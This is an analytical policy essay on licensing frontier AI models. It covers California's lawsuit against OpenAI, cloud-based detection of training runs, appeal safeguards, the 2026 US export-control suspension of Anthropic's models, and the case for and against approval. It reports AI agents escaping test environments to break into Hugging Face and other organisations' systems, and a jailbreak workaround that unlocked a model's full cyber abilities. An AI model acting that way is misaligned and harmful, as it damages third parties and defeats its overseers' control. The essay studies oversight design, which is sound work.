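Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and surrender any profits from them, according to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, adds that the state also seeks repayment of money that people and organisations lost, and a penalty of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. The size of the penalty depends mainly on how the judge counts violations. Each defendant would pay $200,000 if the court counted 80 losses of control, but $2.5 billion if it counted a million misled customers.

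OpenAI replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major laboratory has identified. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the company had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that depart from its instructions. The objection to being singled out has some force, since Anthropic's models also broke into other organisations' systems. That supports a rule covering every developer, but it doesn't answer the charge that OpenAI misled people about its own safeguards.

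Four days earlier, four advocacy groups had sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the same Unfair Competition Law, seeking a court order. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) describes incidents ranging from an attempt to hack a university library in New Mexico to unauthorised access to an Australian government health database. Unlike Bonta, the groups must show that they lost money or property themselves, which the law has required of private plaintiffs since 2004.

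### Courts after harm and approvers before it

A court can usually establish what happened more thoroughly than an approving office can, because it can compel testimony under oath and let each side challenge the other's evidence. It can also order compensation for those who suffered a loss. But Bonta sued four months after the attack, and no judgement can undo the intrusion. The state must also prove its case in court, whereas an approving office could put the burden of proof on OpenAI.

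Suppose OpenAI had needed an office's approval to run its tests in April 2026. The office could have demanded evidence that the agents could not reach the internet and that somebody would notice quickly if they did. If OpenAI had no such evidence, the office could have refused the tests without waiting for a victim. But it would still have had to think of the right questions before the attack. It would also have needed authority over internal testing, which an office that approved only releases would lack.

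A judge can also impose requirements on a company's future conduct. If the court ordered OpenAI to get an outside examiner's consent before each test of a dangerous model, the order would create an approval structure for one company. But it would come after the harm and would not bind OpenAI's rivals.

Carpenter and Ezell note that approval and lawsuits coexist in many areas of regulation, so a government need not choose between them. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the US Supreme Court let a patient who had lost an arm sue a drug company over inadequate warnings, although the FDA had approved the drug's label. AI developers should also remain open to lawsuits after approval. Otherwise, victims of an office's mistake would go uncompensated, and the developer would have less reason to look for dangers the office had missed.

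### Finding training that nobody reported

All of these sanctions depend on knowing that a project exists. Carpenter and Ezell observe that a company can hardly build a dam or a nuclear reactor outside the regulated system, whereas some people do grow their own cannabis for their health. A frontier training run is more like building a reactor, because somebody has to supply, house and power thousands of chips.

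That supplier is often a cloud company, which rents out computers in its data centres. Ansari describes a proposal by Heim and others that cloud companies should keep records for regulators, verify what customers report and cut off those who break the rules. Egan and Heim would also require cloud companies to check the identity of customers who develop advanced AI, as banks do with their customers to prevent money laundering.

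A cloud company can notice a large run without reading the customer's data. Suppose a customer rents 20,000 chips for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds. Each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, and the customer gets 40 per cent of that in practice:

20,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 6.2 × 10²⁵ operations

This is six times the EU's threshold for presumed systemic risk, though below California's threshold for a frontier model. The cloud company sends the regulator the customer's name and the estimate. If the regulator finds no matching notification, it asks the customer for an explanation. The regulator cannot tell from the total alone what the chips were doing, and the customer may have an innocent explanation, such as serving an existing model to its users.

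A dishonest customer could split a training run among seven cloud companies so that each saw fewer than 10²⁵ operations. Slow connections between the sites would make training harder, and a regulator that added up all the reports could still detect the run, unless the customer had used seven different names. Some of the largest developers, including Google, own their data centres, so the company under suspicion would also be the one keeping the records. In those cases the regulator would need other evidence, such as chip sales, electricity use or an employee's report.

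Smaller training runs escape oversight because nobody has to report them. Ansari cites work by Pistillo and Villalobos on four ways to get advanced abilities while staying below a training threshold: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding a model, and giving a model more computing time when people use it. A regulator could lower the threshold, but it would then collect data on many ordinary businesses. It could also monitor how people use finished models, but Ansari warns that this would intrude further on their privacy.

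Foreign developers escape oversight if they use cloud companies that don't have to report to the regulator. The regulator can ban their products, but a ban has no effect on a developer that doesn't sell in the regulator's jurisdiction. A foreign government could hide its own project even more easily. Ansari assessed twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict AI models in use and rated none adequate against a highly capable state.

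Once a model's weights are published, people can use it without a new training run that could be detected. A hosting platform's own controls can still work after someone has fine-tuned away the model's safeguards, but only on people who use the platform. Corvid, the hypothetical customer that altered Halden's model, would therefore probably go undetected if it ran the model on its own computers.

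Detection through cloud companies will probably work best against a large, domestic developer that has failed to report. Even then, the penalty for hiding a run should leave a developer worse off than applying and being refused. Otherwise, strict decisions would encourage developers to hide their runs.

### Holding the approver to account

If the office refuses to let Halden release its next model, Halden may think the office misread a test or favoured a rival. Five safeguards would help expose or correct an arbitrary refusal.

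| Safeguard | How it limits arbitrary refusal | Cost in speed |
|---|---|---|
| Published reasons | Officials must name the evidence that decided the case, so others can compare it with earlier cases | Days of writing and redaction |
| Deadlines | Officials cannot block a project by never answering | Little, but rushed officials may miss something |
| Appeal | People who did not make the decision can overturn it | Weeks before a specialist panel, often more than a year in court |
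| Legislative oversight | Legislators can see patterns, such as one company always waiting longer | Little for any single application, but it takes up staff time |
| Expiry dates | A refusal lapses unless officials justify it again | Repeated reviews |

An office should publish its own reasons because companies may not report them accurately. In a 2015 *BMJ* article, Peter Lurie and colleagues compared companies' press releases with 61 letters in which the FDA had declined to approve a drug. The press releases matched only 14 per cent of the statements in the letters. An AI office would have to leave out details that could help an attacker, but it could still name the failed test, the limit and the result. It should publish reasons for approvals too, so that a company that was refused can check whether a rival was approved on weaker evidence.

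The evidence on deadlines is mixed. In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn found that drugs the FDA approved just before a deadline later had more safety problems than drugs it approved at other times. FDA staff disputed the analysis. An AI office could reduce deadline pressure by allowing one extension, with a published explanation of what its examiners still needed to check.

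American courts can overturn an agency's decision if it is arbitrary, but they usually send the case back to the agency instead of granting the approval themselves. Lawsuits are too slow for frontier AI. If Halden builds a model every 60 days, it will have built six by the time a year-long lawsuit ends. A specialist panel could work faster, with 10 days for the office to give its reasons, 10 for Halden to appeal and 30 for the panel to rule. The office's refusal should stand during those 50 days, because a developer that could release the model while it appealed might get what it wanted just by filing. Halden could still go to court afterwards if it thought the panel had broken the law.

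The EU gives companies a right to reply before the Commission fines them, and its Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The risk of a larger fine discourages companies from appealing just to gain time.

If only developers can appeal, officials risk a lawsuit only when they refuse approval, which gives them a reason to approve doubtful models. A public advocate with access to the confidential evidence could challenge approvals. This would delay some safe releases, and rival developers might press the advocate to object. A window of a few days for challenges would limit the delay.

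Legislators are better placed to examine the office's overall record than to rule on Halden's application. They can ask how many applications it refused, how long each company waited and how often the panel reversed a decision. California's August 2026 hearing served a similar purpose by making officials explain why SB 53 had not covered OpenAI's incident. A legislator who calls the office about one pending application is applying pressure, so the office should publish a record of such contacts.

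Expiry dates can apply to a single refusal or to the whole law. The office might have to renew its refusal of Halden's model after 90 days or let Halden apply again with new evidence. The model should still need approval after a refusal lapses. Otherwise, the office could release it by failing to act. The American law that lets the FDA charge drug companies for reviews expires every five years. Each renewal gives Congress a chance to change the agency's duties, but it also lets the companies bargain for easier terms.

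None of these safeguards will help much if legislators judge officials only by whether an approved model later causes harm. An official could then keep a perfect record by refusing everything. Rosenbacke and colleagues warn of a similar problem with surgeons, who can lower their death rates by turning away the sickest patients. They propose that reviewers of AI laboratories check whether the decision-maker disclosed the evidence, stated the uncertainty and answered warnings in writing. Reviewers could check the office's decisions in the same way, using a random sample of both refusals and approvals.

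## How the United States reviewed frontier models in 2026

In the summer of 2026, the US government took one developer's strongest models off the market and held back another's. It published no reasoned decision in either case, and Congress had passed no law on approving AI models. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* traces the episode to April, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusual hacking abilities. Anthropic gave Mythos only to selected organisations. It later publicly released Fable, which has the same underlying abilities but more safeguards.

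### What the June order offered

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on 2 June. It gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified way of measuring models' cyber abilities and to design a voluntary framework with developers. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Under the framework, a developer could ask whether its model was covered, give the government access to it for up to 30 days, and work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" that would receive it early.

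The 30 days end when the developer gives the model to those partners, which may be well before public release. The order does not limit how long access can then remain restricted to the partners, so a developer that followed every step still could not promise its customers a release date.

Section 3(c) states that nothing in section 3 authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", but this disclaimer does not cover the rest of the order. Elsewhere, the order preserves agencies' existing legal powers and gives nobody a right to enforce its terms in court. The Commerce Department therefore kept its power over exports, which it used ten days later.

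The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies three ways a voluntary scheme could miss dangerous models: major developers could decline to take part, the criteria could be too narrow, or the review could be too short. The criteria are narrow because the threshold is based only on cyber abilities. Halden's hypothetical model, which gave novices usable advice on pathogens, would not be covered unless it was also good at hacking.

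### Eighteen days without Fable 5 and Mythos 5

At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the letter required the company to cut off access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and its own employees. Anthropic complied by turning both models off for everyone. Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff’s Motion* (2026), from a later lawsuit over the government's secrecy, says the company had ninety minutes to comply.

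Bloomberg published the letter four days later. A Harvard Law Review blog essay identifies it as an "is informed" letter, which the department uses to tell one company that it now needs an export licence. Just Security, a law and policy journal, notes that the department has used such letters fairly regularly to control sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China. It had not used them before to control access to an AI model. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, judged the legal authority plausible and the facts unclear. One open question is whether a company exports anything when its model answers a foreigner's prompt. If it does not, much of the order probably lacked a legal basis.

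The government was concerned about a jailbreak, a method of getting a model to bypass its safeguards. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that officials blamed Anthropic's "recklessness", and that Amazon and five other companies testing Fable 5 found a workaround that gave access to the full cyber abilities of the stronger model.

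Anthropic described a much smaller problem. It said that the letter contained no specific details and that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. In the demonstration it reviewed, the model had found a few minor, known software flaws that other public models could also find. Before the launch, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and others had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards without finding a method that worked broadly.

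The two accounts differ on how much the workaround unlocked. An independent examiner could have tested this, but neither side published enough for outsiders to judge. Anthropic had a strong commercial reason to call the problem minor, and it conceded that somebody would probably find a broad jailbreak eventually. Officials may have had intelligence they could not share. Even the Center for American Progress, a critic of the administration, accepts that the action may have been legitimate.

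The government's earlier treatment of Anthropic made its motives for the June order harder to judge. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that in February Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's models, after it refused contract terms that would have allowed their use in autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. The Pentagon then declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Dean Ball, a former adviser to the administration, could not tell whether the June order was an attack on the company or extreme caution about national security. Others thought Anthropic had invited the order by describing Mythos as too dangerous to release widely.

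The government relaxed the controls in two steps. On 26 June it let Anthropic give Mythos to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. On 30 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that a licence was "no longer required" for Mythos or Fable, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable returned the next day.

*Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that Anthropic promised to give federal authorities its frontier models before release, assign research teams to the government's concerns, and work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. Lutnick said the two sides had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests. Another developer could not tell from these statements which change had satisfied the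 department, or whether its own model would pass.

### GPT-5.6 and the choice of early customers

OpenAI had planned to open its GPT-5.6 models to the public on 26 June. Instead, at the government's request, it began with a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news". On 8 July, twelve days after the limited launch, Axios reported that the administration had given the company a "green light" for a broad one. The government issued no public order at either point.

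*The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) relays a CNBC report that by mid-July Anthropic and OpenAI also needed government approval for the lists of organisations that get their new models early. Both companies had previously chosen these organisations themselves. The White House replied that participation was voluntary. CNBC relied on two anonymous sources, and OpenAI's own announcement mentions only sharing a list of names, which does not establish that it needed approval.

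Early access to a model is valuable, particularly if the model finds software flaws. A bank that gets the model first can repair its systems before criminals have the same tool, and a software company can get ahead of its rivals. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration giving a new model to one party's national committee before an election and withholding it from the other. It offers no evidence that anything like this has happened, but the government has not published the partners' names or the criteria for choosing them, so outsiders could not easily detect such favoritism.

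### A finished framework that stayed unpublished

On 3 August a White House official confirmed that the voluntary framework was complete. The next day, representatives of more than ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, went to the White House to review it. Nobody else could read the framework, although it was unclassified. An official told Axios that the lack of classification "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

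Outsiders know about the framework from people who attended the meetings or were briefed on them. By their account, it covers only closed models, whose weights the developer does not release. During a review of up to 30 days, the model would stay in a high-security environment that logs all access, and the company's own employees could make only limited use of it. Officials from several parts of the administration would carry out the review. *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026) reports that the White House had put no single department or official in charge, and that participants were still discussing whether they needed another meeting to settle details.

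If the report about employees is accurate, the framework goes further than the California and New York laws, which require developers to assess internal use but do not make them wait. The exemption for open models is harder to defend, because a developer cannot withdraw them as Anthropic withdrew Fable. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) describes the exempt models as cheaper, and Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia argue that open models improve security and competition. These are reasons to approve many open models, but they do not justify exempting a very capable one from review.

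Secrecy also affects competition among developers. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, points out that only the big companies have read the rules. A smaller developer cannot prepare for requirements it hasn't seen. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, notes that outsiders don't know whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, developers could lose the British institute's help during the review.

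Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, requested the framework in August under the Freedom of Information Act and sued four agencies on 1 September. It reached an agreement with the government that month. But around the start of November, the Office of the National Cyber Director declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

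### Whether this was licensing

The White House says the scheme is voluntary, and the text of the order supports that claim. No published rule requires developers to submit models for review. The June controls came from export law, and OpenAI agreed to a request.

Critics across the political spectrum still call it licensing. The libertarian Cato Institute describes it as "a licensing system in disguise", and the progressive Center for American Progress reaches much the same conclusion. Ball, in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), argues that the order created an involuntary approval regime from the start. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown's CSET, said it was a system of "soft compliance", since a company could not really refuse once the White House saw a security risk.

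For eighteen days in June, Anthropic was legally subject to an approval structure because it needed a licence to give foreigners access. OpenAI could legally have launched GPT-5.6 on 26 June without the government's agreement, but it had just watched officials shut down a rival's models with ninety minutes' notice, so it had good reason to think that refusing would have serious consequences. No public case has shown what happens to a developer that declines to take part in the August framework, so it is unclear whether that framework works the same way.

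### The four stages of accountability

| Stage | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 | August framework, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to account | Voluntary testing before launch, then a licence requirement | Voluntary preview | Voluntary, for closed models above a classified threshold |
| Information | Officials could test Fable's safeguards before launch and later learned of the workaround | OpenAI showed officials its plans and the models' abilities | Access for up to 30 days |
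| Standard | None published | None published | Threshold for coverage classified; no published pass mark |
| Consequence | Worldwide shutdown for 18 days | Limited release for 12 days | Not public |

Officials could test Fable before its launch, so they were better informed than they would have been under any of the state laws. But a forum also has to let the developer respond, and Anthropic could not respond to evidence it had not seen in full. The public learned even less, and on 26 June the Office of Senator Budd (2026) questioned the White House about reports that it had told the government's testing centre to stop publishing its findings.

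The lack of a standard did the most damage, because Anthropic could not know which argument to make. Officials might have required that no known method get past a model's safeguards. Anthropic said that such a rule would halt every new frontier release, because every safeguard in the industry has some weakness. Or officials might have asked whether the workaround gave attackers more help than they could already get from other models, in which case Anthropic's comparison with those models would have been a relevant defence.

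The consequence, by contrast, was strong. At the $27 million a day estimated earlier for a leading developer, eighteen days off the market would cost about $490 million. The government also acted within hours, while California took four months to sue OpenAI. This speed would be valuable in a real emergency. But Rasser (2026) objects in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that officials had no proportionate remedies. A regulator with graduated sanctions could have first ordered Anthropic to restrict cybersecurity requests, and ordered it to shut the models down only if that failed.

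Anthropic got the controls lifted through private talks, not a formal appeal, and no outsider could easily make the administration explain itself. A company called Legion LegalTech sued the government on 23 June, but the controls ended a week later. Courts also have limited power over such controls, because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts most decisions made under it from the general law that lets judges overturn arbitrary agency actions. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) argues that secrecy also disables other checks, since Congress cannot oversee a programme whose terms it has not seen.

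### Whether an informal process is worse than a formal one

The Cato Institute opposes FDA-style approval as slow and open to political abuse, but argues that the White House's process was worse. A regulator that Congress creates must decide on technical grounds tied to specific risks, publish its reasons, and allow criticism and appeal. Its powers have limits that companies can look up. The White House accepted none of these constraints and could use whichever legal tool was available. Companies therefore faced the delays and political risks of licensing without its protections.

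The events in June support most of this. Anthropic had no published standard to meet, and the tool the government used surprised the industry. The events give less support to Cato's conclusion that companies that refuse the voluntary tests will probably face retaliation, because Anthropic had tested Fable with the government for weeks. Bove cites a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. Still, the case is better evidence that taking part in the tests does not protect a developer than that refusing them leads to retaliation.

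One advantage of the informal process is that its delays were short. It held back GPT-5.6's general release for twelve days and kept Fable off the market for eighteen, whereas the FDA takes six to ten months to review a drug. Even the fast appeal sketched in the previous section, which takes 50 days from refusal to ruling, would have ended on 1 August, 32 days after Anthropic got its models back. A formal system would also require every developer above its threshold to apply, including those the White House never noticed. A company on good terms with the president might reasonably prefer private talks.

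That preference depends on staying in favour, which is close to Cato's point. Other developers also learn very little from the outcome of private talks. A published refusal would have shown them which weakness mattered and how to fix it, but after the June controls they had to guess.

But a formal process is not enough. The statute the Commerce Department used in June allowed it to send a private letter to one company, with little prospect of court review. Congress could write an AI law with the same faults. Cato's argument is persuasive as a case for published standards, reasons and appeals, but a law may not include them.

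### What a statute would have changed

If Congress had already created an approval office with published standards and graduated sanctions, Anthropic would have had to show that Fable's safeguards were good enough before hundreds of millions of people could use it. When the report of a workaround arrived, the office could have sent Anthropic the evidence and asked for a reply within two days. If the danger seemed urgent, the office could have suspended the riskiest functions immediately and held a hearing within a week, since a 50-day appeal is too slow for a product already in use. OpenAI would have faced the same rules two weeks later.

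The office could also have targeted the danger directly. Export law made officials restrict access by nationality, although an American criminal can misuse a hacking tool as easily as a foreign criminal can. The R Street Institute, another critic, adds that export controls work only with physical chokepoints. Inspectors can trace a crate of chips by its serial numbers, but a person can use an online model from anywhere. An AI statute could regulate what a model does, and for whom, without treating each answer as an export.

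Testers would not have found the workaround sooner if a statute had required government approval. Government testers and Anthropic's teams had already spent weeks attacking Fable's safeguards, so an approval office relying on the same tests would probably have approved the model and then received the same alarming report. Its officials would still have had to decide from incomplete evidence how serious the problem was. They would also have had to keep some cyber tests secret, because publishing them could help attackers and let developers train models to pass.

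A new office also might not have stopped the president from going around it. Anthropic supports giving the government power to block unsafe models through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". If Congress created such a process but left the export power as it is, the Commerce Department could still send a developer another letter restricting a model that had just been approved. The Center for American Progress therefore wants disclosure and judicial review to apply to any order restricting a model, whichever law the government uses.

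## Deciding whether to require approval at all

A fair procedure for refusing models is worth building only if somebody should have the power to refuse them. Experience with medicines does not settle whether anyone should. Carpenter and Ezell analyse drug approval closely but do not judge whether it is the best policy even for drugs. For frontier AI, the answer depends on how strong the arguments on each side are and on what a government could do instead.

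### The case for approval

Supporters of approval usually rely on four premises, and they need a fifth that they state less often:

1. A frontier model can seriously harm people who neither built it nor bought it.
2. Nobody can undo some of that harm.
3. Fines and damages come too late, or cost too little, to make developers careful enough.
4. A developer that slows down alone loses ground to its rivals, so each goes faster than it thinks wise.
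5. An outside body can tell dangerous models from safe ones often enough to justify the delay.

In a 2023 paper centred on harm to the public, Markus Anderljung and others argued that dangerous abilities can appear in AI models without warning, that developers struggle to prevent misuse once a model is in use, and that the same abilities can spread quickly to other people. Unlike a patient who can refuse a drug, people killed in an epidemic that a model helped to start would have had no chance to refuse the risk.

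In *Licensing high-risk artificial intelligence* (2024), Gianclaudio Malgieri and Frank Pasquale propose treating high-risk AI as unlawful until its developer shows that it is not, for example, discriminatory, manipulative or inaccurate. This rule would protect the people AI is used on as well as its buyers. AI Now Institute's *What can we learn from the FDA model for AI regulation?* calls these people the "subjects" of AI, and they include job applicants ranked by an employer's software. But a court can investigate a biased hiring tool and compensate the applicants afterwards, so this kind of harm is a weaker reason to require approval than an epidemic would be.

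Merlin Stein and Connor Dunlop, who wrote *Safe before sale* (2023) for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, stress how hard it is to reverse a release. They told Tech Policy Press that developers should prove a model safe before selling it. Dunlop contrasted this with Britain's testing institute, which had early access to models but had to find the risks itself. Their point about reversing a release applies more strongly to published weights than to a hosted service such as Fable 5, which its developer can turn off, though turning off a model would not remove a pathogen that somebody had already made with its help.

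In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell argued that lawsuits deter harm poorly if a company could not pay for the harm it might cause, or if its victims would probably never sue. AI Now adds that victims of AI may find it hard to prove what caused their loss. Shavell also argued that liability works better than regulation if the company knows much more about the risk than officials do. Frontier AI has all of these features, so his theory supports both requiring approval and relying on liability.

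A company's limited wealth matters most in the largest disasters. Suppose Halden has $5 billion in assets and a model with a 1 per cent chance of causing $300 billion of damage. The expected damage is $3 billion, but Halden can lose only what it has, so its own expected loss is $50 million. Better safeguards would cost $200 million and halve the risk. Society would avoid $1.5 billion of expected damage, but Halden's expected loss would fall by only $25 million, so it has no financial reason to buy the safeguards.

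### The race between developers

The claim that no developer can slow down alone comes largely from the developers. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on 12 September 2026. Amodei, who began it, said he did so because AI had started to speed up its own development and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over computers across the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

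Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX also develops frontier models, wrote "Dario is right." Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the direction but thought the details needed work, according to Rosenbacke and colleagues.

Companies can rush to release even when all of them would prefer to go slower. Suppose Halden and a rival could each spend two more months testing before a release. The invented figures below show, in millions of dollars, how much more or less each would earn than if both released immediately.

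| | Rival tests | Rival releases immediately |
|---|---|---|
| Halden tests | Halden +50, rival +50 | Halden −250, rival +300 |
| Halden releases immediately | Halden +300, rival −250 | Halden 0, rival 0 |

Halden earns more by releasing immediately than by testing first, whatever its rival does, and the rival is in the same position. An approval law that made both companies test would leave each $50 million better off.

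A law would also avoid an antitrust problem. Rivals that agree to hold back products may break antitrust law, but companies that obey the same statute have not made an agreement with each other. Amodei wrote that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and need government support. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. Altman weakened the case for an exemption by saying that OpenAI need not wait for one, or for a law, before addressing safety (ABC News, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, 2026).

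Anthropic's later conduct suggests that a developer can withstand a short delay alone, but perhaps not a long one. *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the company will now wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one. It also delayed pretraining, the first and largest part of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. Its shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading on the news. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but investors did not clearly punish the delay.

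Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, four to six times as long as the one Anthropic has adopted voluntarily. Anthropic's financial commitments also push it to move quickly. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate that the company signed computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026, and it needs fast-growing revenue to pay for them. The race is a good reason to require long delays by law, but a poor excuse for skipping short ones.

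### Delayed benefits and the advantage of large developers

Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson criticized the idea of an "FDA for algorithms" in 2023. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* repeated the criticism after Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, said the administration might release advanced models only once they were "proven safe". The essay warns that requiring approval for a general-purpose model would delay everything people might do with it, from reading medical scans to finding software flaws. It cites a 1988 protest outside the FDA, where more than 1,000 patients and activists demanded experimental AIDS treatments.

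The essay contrasts the 10 to 15 years a typical drug takes from discovery to registration with the 10 to 15 months an AI model stays current. The comparison exaggerates the regulator's share of the delay, because companies spend most of those years on research and trials, while the FDA's review takes six to ten months. Carpenter and Ezell likewise find that the main cost of approval is the required experiments, not the decision.

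A 30-day review would take up 7 to 10 per cent of a model's 10-to-15-month life, and a six-month review 40 to 60 per cent. Customers still have the previous model while they wait, so they lose only the improvement. The objection about delay therefore still holds for slow or open-ended reviews, and it is a good reason to require officials to count the losses from delay. It is much weaker against a short review of a few models.

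Large developers can also afford approval more easily than small ones. Guha and colleagues worry about licensing's effect on competition, and *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* expects the burden to fall hardest on start-ups, university laboratories and open-source developers. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, compares compulsory tests and audits to a tollbooth that a start-up reaches just as it becomes a frontier developer. If an application cost $20 million, an invented figure, a company with $20 billion in annual revenue would earn that amount in nine hours, Halden in nine days, and a start-up with annual sales of $10 million in two years.

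Stein and Dunlop reply that the cost of data and computing already keeps most companies out. Stein cites an estimate by The Future Society, a non-profit, that the EU's strictest rules for general-purpose models would add less than 2 per cent to costs, although FDA-style approval would require more than those rules. Dunlop suggests copying the European Medicines Agency, which helps small companies with their applications and may reduce their fees.

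Lower fees would not help a start-up that runs out of money while waiting for approval. Carpenter and Ezell also suspect that approval works best when an industry has few firms. If they are right, a regulator might find a concentrated industry convenient and do little to help new firms enter. The objection is therefore partly right, because approval could preserve the concentration even though it probably would not create it.

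Some critics distrust approval requirements because large developers ask for regulation. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei is sincere but argues that Amodei's September proposals all benefit Anthropic. This is a reason to keep developers from writing the thresholds and tests, but not to reject approval requirements, because a rule can benefit a company and still protect the public.

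### Rivals abroad

Many American officials fear that any delay at home would help China. ABC News lists competition with China among the obstacles to slowing down, along with the companies' pursuit of profit and President Trump's opposition. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that slowing American developers would also slow Chinese ones, because the American models they could draw on would be less capable. A developer can, for example, train its own model on a rival model's answers. How much a US slowdown would slow Chinese developers depends on how much they rely on such methods.

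Amodei argues that slowing from an extremely fast pace to a somewhat fast one gives up little strategic advantage. Mowshowitz (2026) agrees in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the United States has enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions and can restrain China in other ways.

The stage at which approval applies also affects how much of its lead a developer loses. If officials take 60 days to approve each release and the developer trains its next model in the meantime, every model reaches customers 60 days late, but the delay does not grow. If the developer must wait 60 days before using each model to build the next, the delays add up. After three generations it is 180 days behind where it would have been, which is enough to erase a six-month lead.

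The objection is therefore weak against requiring approval for releases but strong against requiring it for internal use. This is a problem for supporters of approval, because internal use is where the danger that worries Amodei most arises, that of AI speeding up its own development. One government cannot resolve this conflict alone. AI Futures Project suggests starting with domestic rules and then trying to extend them internationally, which makes sense if the lead lasts until the international rules are in place.

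### False assurance, political abuse and free expression

Official approval may lead people to trust a model more than the evidence warrants. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay that supports approval, concedes that regulators often lack the information to make good decisions, a point that goes back to the economist Friedrich Hayek. The essay also describes the Collingridge dilemma, which is that people can rarely foresee what a technology will do until it is too late to control it easily. Officials who lack information have a reason to wait until they know more, but by then the technology may be hard to control.

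Anthropic's position changed for this reason. In 2023 and 2024 it thought that a law might miss the real dangers and create pointless paperwork, so in 2025 it supported disclosure laws. Amodei now thinks the risks are clear enough to test for, and cites Mythos's hacking abilities. That may be true of hacking, which testers can measure directly, but it is less clearly true of loss of control, which Khan finds no accepted way to measure.

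Karpf makes a different complaint about false assurance, concerning the evaluators inside Anthropic. If they earn a fifth of what the engineers beside them earn, they will eventually apply for the engineers' jobs, and if they earn the same, the money will come from people with a stake in the company. Karpf thinks such monitoring fails unless a government backs it. This objection to voluntary oversight strengthens the case for a public body with real powers.

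An approving office can reduce false assurance by publishing what it tested and what it did not. But no procedure can make up for a test that misses the danger, and in the earlier example a weak test removed nearly all of the veto's value. This objection holds up best because it casts doubt on the fifth premise, on which all the others depend.

Political abuse is also a risk, as the White House's treatment of Anthropic and OpenAI showed. Amodei would limit the power to block a model to four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that makes the other three worse. The law would also have to protect developers against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Even a power limited to these risks could be abused, because almost any strong model has some hacking ability that an unfriendly official could call unacceptable. However, a ban on approval requirements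 would not have prevented the events of June, since the government used an export law.

In the United States, requiring approval may also conflict with the constitutional protection of speech. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* argues that such a requirement resembles a prior restraint, an order that stops speech before it reaches an audience. This argument has some support in *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), in which federal appeal judges held that the government could not require an export licence for publishing encryption source code. The court later withdrew the ruling to rehear the case, so it is not binding.

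An older case, *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), could cause more trouble. In it, the Supreme Court required film censors to decide quickly, carry the burden of proof, and allow prompt review by a judge. If judges applied the same test to AI, a law that made developers prove their models safe would fail.

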